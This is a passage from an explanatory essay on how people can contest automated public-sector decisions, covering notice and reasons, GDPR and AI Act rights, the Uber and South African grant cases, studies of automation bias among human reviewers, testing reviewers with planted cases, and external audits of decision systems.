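Recourse, meaning what a claimant could change about her own situation, is separate from challenging a decision. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, use the word more loosely, for the ability to alter an outcome, and treat it as one part of contestability. An agency that confuses recourse with challenge can cost claimants money. Suppose the agency wrongly stops a claimant's payments in March and advises her to file her reports on time. She does, and her payments restart in June. A successful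 challenge would have returned the three months of payments she lost, but the time limit for bringing one may have passed while she was following the advice. The agency's letter should present the advice and the option to challenge separately, and make clear that following the advice does not mean accepting the decision.

### Notice, reasons and records

The agency can tell people that a machine is involved when they apply, when they are flagged, or when they receive a decision. Notice in the decision letter matters most, because by then people have something to dispute. A sentence about "automated processing" in a privacy policy is less useful than a notice that reads, "Our computer system flagged your claim on 3 March. Nobody checked the flag before we stopped your payment." The notice should also mention any right to a human decision. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million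 euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites research that found nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right. Participants in an American workshop on government AI recommended in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* that agencies notify the public before deciding to adopt a system, while people can still object to its use.

The agency must also give the record and the rule behind its decision, either in the first letter or on request. Giving reasons only on request saves work, but the time limit for an appeal may keep running while the claimant waits, so the limit should start when she receives the reasons.

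Requests for data can cause a longer delay. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for personal data and can sometimes take two more. If the agency allows 30 days for an appeal, a claimant may have to argue about a record she has not seen. The agency could avoid this by enclosing the records that affected the score and sending the rest of the file within a few days. The Lawfare workshop also recommended that agencies not let contractors use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

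Many claimants will need an adviser to make sense of the file. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the output of a welfare fraud detection system. They established what counsellors needed to know, turned this into requirements, and built and evaluated both rough and more finished versions. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, simple explanations that took account of how the information might affect clients emotionally. The explanations helped counsellors find grounds for a challenge and discuss the case with clients, although human intervention remained crucial.

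This suggests that an agency should explain its appeal procedure at least as carefully as its model. However, the study evaluated an interface rather than real appeals, so it does not show that more wrong decisions would be reversed. Claimants without a counsellor may also need something different. The researchers found conversational explanations useful because counsellors could ask about whatever they wanted. But if a language model writes the answers, the agency has to test whether they are true.

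### Evidence, payment and the reviewer

The claimant must be able to add information the system did not have. The Lawfare workshop used the example of a benefit that depends on "medical necessity". If the software considers ten factors, an applicant should still be able to prove necessity with an eleventh, because the statute sets the test. An online form with a fixed list of reasons prevents this. The agency should also accept phone calls, visits and paper documents, and reviewers should be free to believe a credible explanation when no document exists.

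The agency then has to decide whether to keep paying her while it reconsiders, pay a reduced amount, or stop and repay her if she wins. In the American health programme Medicaid, a state must usually continue a recipient's services if she asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect. The state may recover the cost if she loses, which protects public money but may scare people with good cases away from asking for a hearing. Stopping payment first is the harshest choice, because someone who wins after eight months may already have lost her home. The hypothetical agency could keep paying until it decides, and reclaim the money only if it proves deliberate fraud.

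Whoever reviews the case needs the power to change the result. In draft guidance described by PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority argued that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. Kenya's regulator adopted a similar requirement in 2026. The agency could first offer review by a colleague of the original caseworker, who can act fastest, and then by an independent tribunal, which is the most impartial. The route fails at this step if the reviewer may check only whether staff followed the procedure. Reviewers may also miss mistakes, and how many they notice depends on how they work.

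Agencies often set a strict deadline for claimants and none for themselves. The invented agency could promise a decision within 20 working days and restart payment automatically if it misses that deadline. Delay would then cost the agency money, so its managers would have a reason to employ enough reviewers. Some ineligible people would receive payments during a backlog, but the agency has far more control over its backlog than claimants do.

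If the claimant wins, the agency should pay what it owes her, cancel any resulting debt, and tell other bodies that received the flag about the outcome. It also has to correct her file. If the duplicated €200 stays there, it will again add 6 points under the illustrative formula, raising her score from 3 to 9, and the system will flag her again.

### From one claimant to everyone affected

Suppose that 10% of the 3,500 wrongly flagged claimants appeal and 80% of those win (illustrative figures). The agency then corrects 280 cases, and for each one there are about 12 other wrong flags. If 40 of the 280 involve the same payroll software, about 500 people may have lost payments because of it, assuming they were as likely to appeal as anyone else. The agency could search its records for the software, restore all the payments and fix the import. Inviting people to come forward would be cheaper,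 but it would probably miss most of those who did not appeal the first time.

Agencies often keep using a rule after people successfully appeal decisions based on it. Australian tribunals repeatedly ruled against Robodebt's income averaging while the government went on using it. Someone has to look for patterns in successful appeals and have the authority to suspend a rule.

Individual appeals are also a weak way to challenge a rule, because a claimant who has her money back has little reason to continue. An agency can protect a bad rule by settling every case that might reach a court. A charity or trade union can collect many cases, pay a statistician and ask a court to strike down the rule for everyone, but this may take years, and claimants may not recover what they lost even if the court agrees. Claimants therefore need a quick individual route to recover their money, as well as a collective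 route that lets organisations challenge rules and systems.

### What European and British law guarantee

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that two of the three exceptions explicitly require an opportunity to contest the decision with a human. Those two cover decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency will usually rely on the third, which covers decisions that a law authorises. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them, so a benefits claimant may have a weaker guarantee than a bank's customer.

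Having a person make the final decision may not take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the member states appeared to have dropped the rewrite, and a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right with exceptions. A draft report in the European Parliament also largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according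 to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations could start only after Parliament had agreed its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions adopt a new text.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system, including systems used for benefits. A person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, this right also applies when a human makes the final decision. But it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the case,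 and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, so a claimant who relies on Article 86 before then may not succeed.

The United Kingdom has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with provisions that generally allow such decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. When a significant decision has "no meaningful human involvement", the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can define that phrase further by regulation. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's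 Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

British claimants therefore depend more on what happens after a decision, and on whether a person was meaningfully involved in making it. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply this test inconsistently. An agency that wrongly believes its caseworkers are meaningfully involved might offer none of the safeguards.

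### Uber's automated suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and for not informing drivers adequately about automated decisions. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which it dates to between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice.

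Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine may be overturned, since PPC Land cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or were being challenged.

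Uber also pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. In her view, a later appeal does not make up for the lack of human review, at least when a person immediately loses their income.

The case shows a strength and a weakness of collective challenge. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Swiss group PersonalData.io helped them seek data about the decisions, which a driver alone might have struggled to obtain and interpret. Together they challenged the use of the system, but the regulator's decision came six years later. That was too late for a driver suspended in 2019, who needed someone to look at her case that week. The fine does not compensate her either, so PersonalData.io is preparing a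 class action.

### How much procedure is worth paying for

In the United States, the Due Process Clause of the Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain benefits. It does not bind private companies such as Uber. People must receive notice that allows them to present their objections, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) governs how much procedure they are owed beyond that. George Eldridge lost his disability benefit after officials reviewed medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. He could respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the hearing should have come first. The Supreme Court weighed three considerations:

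1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help.
3. The government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost because the Court considered the medical evidence fairly reliable and because his benefit, unlike the welfare payments in an earlier case, did not depend on financial need. Claimants at the invented agency would have a stronger argument, because they need the money for rent and 70% of the flags are wrong.

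Suppose the agency had a person review all 5,000 flags before stopping any payment, and reviewers caught 60% of the wrong flags. The table uses the same share of people who appeal and win for both arrangements. All figures are illustrative.

| | Appeal only | Review first, then appeal |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly flagged | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Spared before payment stops | 0 | 2,100 |
| Lose payment and appeal | 350 | 140 |
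| Win on appeal | 280 | 112 |
| Never put right | 3,220 | 1,288 |

At €60 each, the reviews cost €300,000. If a wrongful stop costs a claimant €1,500, including the lost payment, late fees and debts, sparing 2,100 people avoids losses of €3.15 million. The reviews would cover their cost if they spared only 200 people, or fewer than 6% of those wrongly flagged.

If each review takes two weeks and the benefit is €200 a week, the agency will also pay the 1,500 ineligible claimants €600,000 while it reviews their cases. If reviewers wrongly clear a tenth of those claimants, at a cost of €1,500 each, that adds €225,000. This brings the total cost to €1.125 million, still well below the losses avoided.

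*Mathews* weighs the claimants' losses against the agency's costs, so the calculation includes both. A finance ministry might object that this mixes two budgets. The agency keeps any payment it wrongly stops, so its own accounts would show €300,000 spent on reviews plus payments to another 2,100 people. But the agency owes those people the money, so it cannot reasonably treat keeping it as a saving.

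The *Mathews* test measures the value of a procedure mainly by the mistakes it prevents. But the job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed seemed to value an appeal just as much when mistakes were rare, and Lazar and Abiri would require some procedure whatever the test's result. The test is also based on typical cases, so it can give too little weight to a few people who would suffer unusually badly. It seems best suited to deciding how much procedure to add to a minimum of notice, reasons and a person who can reverse the decision.

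American rules below the constitutional level have been less stable. The Lawfare workshop made its recommendations under an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That April, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum instructing federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, to people affected by "high-impact" AI. Claimants generally cannot enforce such a memorandum in court, and it does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes. From January 2027, California will require many businesses to give notice of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and generally to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included an appeal to a human where technically feasible, but postponed it before it took effect.

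### South Africa's social grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to about 8 million people with little or no other income. The country's social security agency checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. The legal scholar Gaffley explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the automated result as definitive.

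Some of the records used in the checks were wrong. In 2020 the agency rejected 3.3 million applications, 2.1 million of them because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. It later admitted that up to 85% of those 2.1 million rejections may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: 20 Years of Sassa*. The bank check also relied on the doubtful inference that money entering an account is income. In Daily Maverick, two lawyers who represented a friend of the court in the case imagine someone whose relatives send her money for an aunt's funeral. The agency rejects her application because of the deposits and gives her no chance to explain them.

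Appeals, which were also online only, do not seem to have corrected many mistakes. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants in the court case put the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly excluded, at most one in 33 of those wrongly excluded got the decision reversed.

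The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules themselves. In January 2025 the High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It also ordered the government to allow applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income threshold with the cost of living. The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal, where judges asked at a hearing on 25 August 2026 whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed*.

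The National Treasury told the court that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. *Mathews* is not South African law, but its categories help separate the costs combined in that figure. Staffing offices where people can apply in person is a cost of procedure, while paying the grant to people who were already entitled to it is not. Raising the grant and the threshold is a policy change, and the case for it does not depend on how accurate the checks are.

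Even perfect appeals might not have solved the problem. The government introduced the monthly bank test to stay within a R44 billion budget meant for 10.5 million people, and only 5.2 million qualified under the new rules. A reviewer who correctly applied the rule that deposits count as income would still have rejected the woman with the funeral money. Changing that rule required a collective challenge, which began in July 2023.

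### Scoring contestability

Moreira and colleagues propose a Contestability Assessment Score, which rates how contestable a system is from 0 to 1, based on a questionnaire about eight properties. The last column gives hypothetical answers for the invented agency.

| Property | Scoring | Invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0 to 2, with 2 for a model that people can read | 1 |
| Who can contest | 0 to 2, with 1 for experts only | 2 |
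| Traceability | Five parts, such as error tracking, worth 0 to 2 each | 10 |
| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Adapting after challenges | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Audit | 0 to 2, with 2 for an independent external audit | 1 |
| Ease of contesting | Ten yes-or-no items, such as fee waivers and help | 9 |
| Quality of explanations | Users' ratings, up to 50 points | 40 |

If every property counted equally, the agency would score about 0.78, even while stopping payments during appeals, taking eight months over each appeal and correcting only 280 of 3,500 wrong flags. None of the eight properties directly measures how often a justified challenge succeeds. A high score for good logs can also offset low scores elsewhere, although logs are of little use to a claimant whose reviewer has no power to help her.

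The questionnaire also relies on institutions to assess themselves, and they have an incentive to be generous. Users rate how well they understand explanations, so a clear but false explanation could score well. Even so, the questionnaire could help an agency find gaps before launch, such as a lack of help in other languages.

The paper's formal definition of contestability is better in one respect, because it includes the success rate of whichever stakeholder does worst, so a high average could not hide a group that never wins. Another part of the definition is very weak, because it treats the whole system as contestable if each stakeholder could win a challenge in at least one possible case. An appeal body that rejected 99% of appeals might meet this condition.

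An agency could learn more by estimating what share of wrongly stopped claimants get their money back, and how long it takes. Appeal records alone are not enough for this, because most of those claimants never appeal. The agency would also need someone to recheck a random sample of the stopped claims that nobody challenged. In the illustrative case, the agency could truthfully report that claimants win 80% of their appeals, while the sample would show that only 8% of wrongly stopped claimants had the decision corrected.

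## Making human review effective

The cost estimate for the invented agency's reviews assumed that reviewers catch 60% of wrong flags and mistakenly clear 10% of correct ones. Real reviewers may do much worse. A reviewer improves a machine's decisions only if she can tell which ones are wrong. She can fail by relying too heavily on the machine's output (automation bias), either following bad advice or overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. She can also fail by rejecting advice that is better than her own judgement (algorithm aversion), which can be just as harmful. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

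### Reviewers who know no more than the machine

The best-known early experiment is Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited 554 people online and asked each to estimate the risk that each of 25 criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a score from a model the researchers had trained. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew whether each had been arrested again or missed a court date.

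People without the score had a false-positive rate of 17.7%, and people with it 14.8%. The score alone achieved 10.1%, so participants would have done better by copying it. Their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced predictions about black defendants 26% more strongly than predictions about white defendants.

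The participants were not judges, and they had little chance to add information that the model did not use, because they saw only its five inputs plus the defendant's race and gender. A caseworker who can call an employer has a much better chance of finding relevant facts that a model leaves out.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued from this kind of evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers blame the official who approved a mistake. He proposed that an agency publish evidence that its form of review works, and win public approval, before it uses a system. This proposal is sensible even if people review better than he thought, because an agency that has never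 measured its reviewers cannot know what protection they provide.

### Why the studies disagree

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of people who use AI to analyse data. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The difference seems to lie in who took part and whether the task resembled their work:

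- Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task.
- Two used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own.
- Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.
- All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

The first three groups add up to ten, so the counts are slightly unreliable. The pattern still suggests that caseworkers would be less prone to automation bias than online volunteers. But the experts also had more reason to care about the result, so the pattern does not show whether expertise or motivation reduced their bias.

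Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

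The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. The researchers counted refusals of correct advice in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. Both figures are probably too high, because the number of trials matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which apparently includes rounds where the participant was already right and had nothing to change. The researchers credit military education and experience with AI for the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but they cannot isolate the effect of either. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people became familiar with AI in between. It is still useful for an agency to know that cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

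Experienced professionals can also resist good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had help from a "generic" AI system that favoured men and Germans, some from a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality, and some had no help. Even when the system clearly favoured one applicant, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following it.

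Even weak influence changed who won. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports far higher compliance on a similar task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency therefore has to measure the bias in its own reviewers rather than rely on a figure from another study.

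### Warning reviewers that the machine may be biased

If reviewers follow discriminatory advice, one remedy is to tell them about the discrimination. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 laypeople who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on black and on white candidates was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with a recommendation, and 11 with both a recommendation and the chart.

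Chance could explain nearly all of this fall. Participants decided eight cases alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and gaps calculated from fewer cases tend to be larger by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time about both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. The researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of cases, but these gaps are still similar to the ones they observed.

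Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Participants agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the version with the chart harder to use. The AI's recommendations were right only half the time by design, so the study cannot show whether such a chart helps people catch the mistakes of a system that is usually right.

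### Overruling the machine in practice

From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score before every pretrial decision. Green and Chen recount that the score recommended release without bail for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level. In Allegheny County, call workers who decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate overrode most recommendations based on mistaken scores. The gap between the shares of black and white children they selected was 9%, but it would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. The workers had heard the caller's account and could weigh facts that the score left out.

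How often officials overrule a system does not show whether they are right to overrule it. A reviewer who overrules nothing may be inattentive, or the system may be excellent. Randomised trials can help distinguish the two, but few exist. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) identifies only one with fully public results, a trial that tested how a risk score affected judges' decisions at bail hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that even this trial had no condition in which the score decided alone, which makes it harder to tell whether the judges made better decisions than the score would have.

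### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when it should change, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. An agency must change how it organises the work to meet these conditions.

Reviewers need enough time for each file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The invented agency should work out how long a proper check takes and set the daily caseload accordingly. If its reviewers cannot check every flagged claim at that pace, it should flag fewer claims.

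A reviewer also needs information that the machine lacked, such as a payslip or the claimant's explanation. She should form a view of the file before she sees the score, because Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it first. The agency could mix some unflagged claims into her pile so that she does not assume every file contains a problem.

The reviewer needs real authority to overturn a flag. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The agency should therefore write down the grounds for overturning a flag and let the reviewer restore payment herself. Her training should cover how often flags are wrong and which facts the data omit. Reviewers need such training for systems with explicit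 rules too. De Troya and colleagues warn that caseworkers may trust Avola, the Dutch welfare software, too much because it seems simply to apply the law.

An agency can unintentionally discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI system. If a reviewer must write a justification only when she overturns a flag, or if payments she restores count against her savings target, agreeing is easier. The agency should ask for a short reason either way and judge her on whether her decisions were right.

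Even a well-equipped reviewer may lose interest. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections made any difference. They liked a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review and share cases with colleagues, but they still doubted that their work mattered. Telling the agency's reviewers what happened to the claims they overturned might help more than redesigning their screens.

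### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions law for high-risk systems, once those duties apply. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
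- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

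According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency might therefore appear to comply by giving a trained caseworker an override button, even if she never presses it.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but may approve oversight that does not work. An experiment can show whether overseers notice errors, but it costs more, and its results may not hold in another office. They suggest adding an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For a system that stops people's income, running the experiment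 from the start seems worth the cost.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The invented agency could test its reviewers as follows. All the figures are illustrative.

1. A separate team investigates past flags until it has 100 that were certainly wrong and 100 that were certainly right. It should not take the wrong ones only from successful appeals, because those claimants may have had unusually clear evidence.
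2. The team removes the outcomes, updates the dates, and mixes the 200 files into the ordinary caseload over several weeks. Reviewers know that the agency runs such tests but not which files belong to them.
3. The team intercepts decisions on the planted files so that nobody's payment changes.
4. It counts how many flags of each kind the reviewers overturned.

Suppose reviewers overturn 60 of the 100 wrong flags and 10 of the 100 right ones. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%. The catch rate alone could mislead, because reviewers who overturned 60 flags of each kind would have the same rate without being able to tell wrong flags from right ones.

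A measure called d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, combines the two results. It assumes that each file gives the reviewer an impression of how likely the flag is to be wrong. Impressions of wrong flags and of right flags form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The reviewer overturns a flag when her impression passes some cut-off. To calculate d′, the team converts each overturn rate into its position on a standard bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

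d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

With 100 files of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. A d′ of zero means the reviewers cannot tell wrong flags from right ones at all.

| Reviewers | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to overturn | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1.5 |
| As tested | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Ready to overturn | 84 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.5 |
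| Guessing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 |

The first three groups are equally good at telling correct flags from mistaken ones but use different cut-offs. Better information or training could raise d′. Changing the instructions may only move the cut-off, but that can still be worthwhile. Across the agency's 5,000 flags, the "ready to overturn" group would spare 840 more eligible people than the tested group but also clear 300 more ineligible claims. If each mistake costs €1,500, as in the earlier costing, the agency should tell its reviewers to overturn more readily.

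The test measures the office's overall catch rate more precisely than any one reviewer's. If ten reviewers share the files, each sees about ten wrong flags, and someone who catches six could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The team should report results by type of mistake, since reviewers might notice most modelling errors but almost no duplicated payroll entries. It should repeat the test after any major change to the system or the staff.

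### Should a second AI system do the reviewing?

A second AI system could read all 5,000 flagged files in full without getting bored or worrying about contradicting a manager. The agency could test it with the same planted cases. How much it adds depends on whether it catches errors that people miss.

Suppose the second system also catches 60% of wrong flags. If its mistakes are independent of the reviewers', it will catch 24 of the 40 that the reviewers missed, for a total of 84. But if 30 of those 40 come from incorrect records that both the reviewers and the second system accept, it will catch none of those 30 and perhaps six of the other ten, for a total of 66. And if the second system also wrongly clears 10% of the right flags, and either it or a reviewer can clear a claim, together they will wrongly clear up to 19% of them.

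The second system is even more likely to share errors with the first, because both read the same file and may have learned from the same past decisions. Buying it from another supplier may not be enough, since Bone and colleagues found that language models from different developers often rejected the same job applicants. Giving it different evidence would probably help more. A system that checks payslips against the employer's figures could find the duplicated €200 that a second reading of the file would miss.

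The agency also has to decide what reviewers see. Agreement between two systems looks like strong evidence, even when both relied on the same wrong record, so a reviewer may be less willing to overrule them. It would be safer to use the second system only to identify flags that may be wrong and send those to a reviewer first. A person would still need to review the remaining flags before payment stops.

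## Auditing the system from outside

An agency that plants test cases among its reviewers' files is still evaluating itself, because it picks the cases, decides which flags were certainly wrong, and can withhold a bad result. An audit is an examination by someone other than the operator, using tests, records or both. How much it can establish depends mostly on what the operator lets the auditor see and on whether the auditor can independently determine which decisions were right.

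### Fixing the claim

The claim that "the system is fair and accurate" is too vague for an auditor to disprove. The invented agency might instead claim that between January and June, version 4 of its system stayed within the limits in its fairness requirement, with no group's false-positive rate above 4% and no two groups' rates more than 2 percentage points apart. (All figures for this agency are illustrative.) The auditor should write down her measure, sample and method of analysis before she sees any results, because someone who tries several measures can usually find a flattering one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) mentions a form of this called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models with the most desirable figures.

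The claim also has to cover enough of the process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. The audit examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings over five years, across seven stages. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Testing how the platform ranked candidates could not have revealed this absence.

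### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, she can send inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, she can also examine part of the model, and with white-box access, all of it, including its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The table splits outside-the-box access into two categories and adds another for what anyone can see without permission.

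| Access | What it could reveal at the invented agency | What it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Letters without reasons, complaints that share a pattern | How common the problem is, since people who complain are not a random sample |
| Queries | Whether changing the nationality in a file changes the score | What staff do with the score |
| Records of decisions | Who lost payments, by group and month | Why the model gave a score, and anyone who never entered the records |
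| Model internals | Rare failures, or a factor that stands in for nationality | Whether the threshold was reasonable |
| Staff and documents | Who chose the threshold, and which warnings they received | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testing can miss rare failures. An auditor who has the parameters can calculate which changes to a file would move the score most, and look for failures there. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend queries as the minimum because they give evidence about the system itself and are easy to repeat. They add that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same system that decides real claims.

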